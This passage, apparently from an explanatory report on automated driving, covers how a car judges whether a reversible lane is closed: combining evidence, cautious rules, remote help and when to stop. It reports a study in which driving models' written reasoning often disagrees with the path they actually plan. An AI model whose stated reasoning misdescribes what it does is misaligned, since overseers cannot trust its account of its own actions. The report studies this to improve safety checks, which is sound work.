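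Suppose a reversible lane carries traffic into town until 3 p.m. and out of town afterwards. The changeover used to be at 4 p.m., and the city moved it last month. At 3.30 p.m. an automated car is driving into town in the next lane and could move into the reversible one, which is now closed to it. The evidence depends on the circumstances:

| Check | Map current, road busy | Map out of date, road busy | Map out of date, road empty, signal lost in glare |
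|---|---|---|---|
| HD map with hours | Closed | Open | Open |
| Overhead signal | Closed | Closed | No reading |
| Other vehicles | Closed | Closed | Little or no evidence |
| Road authority's feed | Closed | Closed | Closed, if up to date |

In the last column, only the feed keeps the car out. If the authority updates the feed from the same old timetable as the map, nothing keeps the car out, and the feed and map agree only because they share a source.

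The car can combine the evidence with a standard rule for odds:

new odds that the lane is open = old odds × P(observation if open) / P(observation if closed)

Suppose the old map makes the car 90% confident that the lane is open (odds of 9 to 1). In rush hour, the car would see an oncoming vehicle in the lane within a few seconds 80% of the time if the lane were closed to it, and 1% of the time if it were open. Seeing one oncoming vehicle reduces the odds to 9 × 0.01 / 0.80, or about 0.11, which lowers the chance that the lane is open from 90% to about 10%.

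An empty road is harder to interpret. By the same figures, seeing no oncoming vehicle raises the odds to 9 × 0.99 / 0.20, or about 45, which makes the car 98% confident in a wrong answer. On a public holiday, oncoming vehicles would be in view only 5% of the time even if the lane were closed to the car, so an empty lane should leave the car's confidence at about 90%. Software that assumed normal traffic on a holiday would still raise it to 98%.

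Vehicles travelling the same way can also mislead. If a car treats the one ahead as a sign that the lane is open, it can repeat that car's mistake, and so can every car behind it. This matters for fleets whose cars run identical software, as did the three Waymos that entered the same closure near Burlingame.

A cautious rule would keep the car out of the reversible lane if any check indicates that the lane is closed. If each of the four checks wrongly indicated a closure 2% of the time, independently of the others, the car would avoid an open lane on 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of its passes. This mistake does little harm when there is an ordinary lane alongside. For the last column, the rule would also have to require positive evidence of the lane's current direction, such as a green arrow, before the car enters.

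### Models that reason in words

A car that could read a "no entry 3–7 p.m." sign and work out what it means might need few training examples of reversible lanes. Several driving models now generate written reasoning before outputting a path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested such models on KITScenes LongTail, their dataset of 1,000 recorded scenes, which include road closures, construction zones, accidents and bad weather.

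They scored each planned path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with reference paths. A path like the expert's earns up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the driving instruction up to 4. Leaving the road earns 1 and crashing 0. Three models without written reasoning had average scores between 2.74 and 3.52. The four driving models with reasoning scored as follows:

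| Model | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Scenes where the path matched all stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes, which is true of three of the four. But removing the reasoning hardly changed the scores, and slightly improved them for three models. The better results must therefore come mostly from something other than the written reasoning, possibly the training data. The study doesn't vary how many rare examples a model trains on, so it can't show that reasoning reduces the number needed.

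Across ten models, including general-purpose ones, the planned path did not match the stated actions in 50% to 97% of scenes. In one example, the model's written reasoning was to slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of the lane was closed, but its planned path went straight ahead at the same speed. A car could likewise output the correct hours for a reversible lane and then drive into that lane at the wrong time.

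The actions a model stated were often better than the path it produced. When Wagner and colleagues turned the stated actions into a path with a simple model of the car's motion, eight of the ten models scored higher, by up to 1.34 points. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners in the test. When Alpamayo 2's stated actions conflicted with its path and the two scored differently, the stated actions scored higher only 38% of the time, so always following them would have made its driving worse. A developer could use the stated reasoning as a check and reject any path that enters a lane the reasoning has identified as closed.

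None of these paths was used to steer a car, and the scores correlate only moderately (0.59) with closed-loop test scores. Wagner and colleagues also write that decision-making, rather than perception, has long been the bottleneck in rare situations. The Waymos that failed to recognise closure signs in Phoenix are a counterexample, because better reasoning won't help a car respond to a sign it hasn't detected.

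### Operating limits, remote help and stopping

The simplest protection against a known reversible lane is to keep the car off that street, or out of that lane, in the hours around each changeover. This requires no model of the lane and works equally well against stickers placed there, but it makes routes longer and loses the operator some trips. Such limits help much less with temporary closures, as Waymo found with its freeway restrictions in November.

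Remote staff can interpret a confusing scene, but this adds wages and delay. If 4,000 cars each asked for help once an hour and each request took two minutes, about 133 staff would be busy at any moment on average. A storm or a power cut that knocked out traffic lights across a city could produce far more requests at once, so the operator would need either many idle staff or cars that can wait safely.

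Remote help also depends on the car requesting it. Lou and colleagues' mapping model could be wrong about a fork while reporting high confidence, so a car that requests help only when its confidence is low might drive past without doing so. Disagreement between independent checks is therefore a better trigger for a request than the lane model's own confidence.

If no help arrives in time, the car can stop. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, a fairly gentle rate, takes about 21 metres from 25 mph but more than 160 metres and ten seconds from 70 mph. A stopped car is a hazard on a freeway, and roadworks often remove the shoulder where it could pull over.

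How readily a car should stop depends on the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the lane ahead is closed, stopping is the better choice when

p > harm of a needless stop / harm of entering a closed lane

If entering is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop once p exceeds 1%. A needless stop does more harm in heavy, fast traffic, so the threshold should be higher there. Attackers can exploit a low threshold, since a marking that raises p only slightly would then be enough to block a street.

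In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, the attacks generally affected Interfuser, a driving model with a separate safety controller, less than Transfuser, which has none. But Interfuser's caution slowed it down. Even with no attack, it made so many unnecessary stops on the single test route that it ran out of time after 74% of the distance, while Transfuser finished. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to a backup controller and park safely after AD² raises an alarm, but they leave this to future work.

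A car that has already entered a closed reversible lane can't make itself safe by stopping there, because oncoming drivers have a green arrow. It has to leave the lane first, so it needs to know which neighbouring lane is open.
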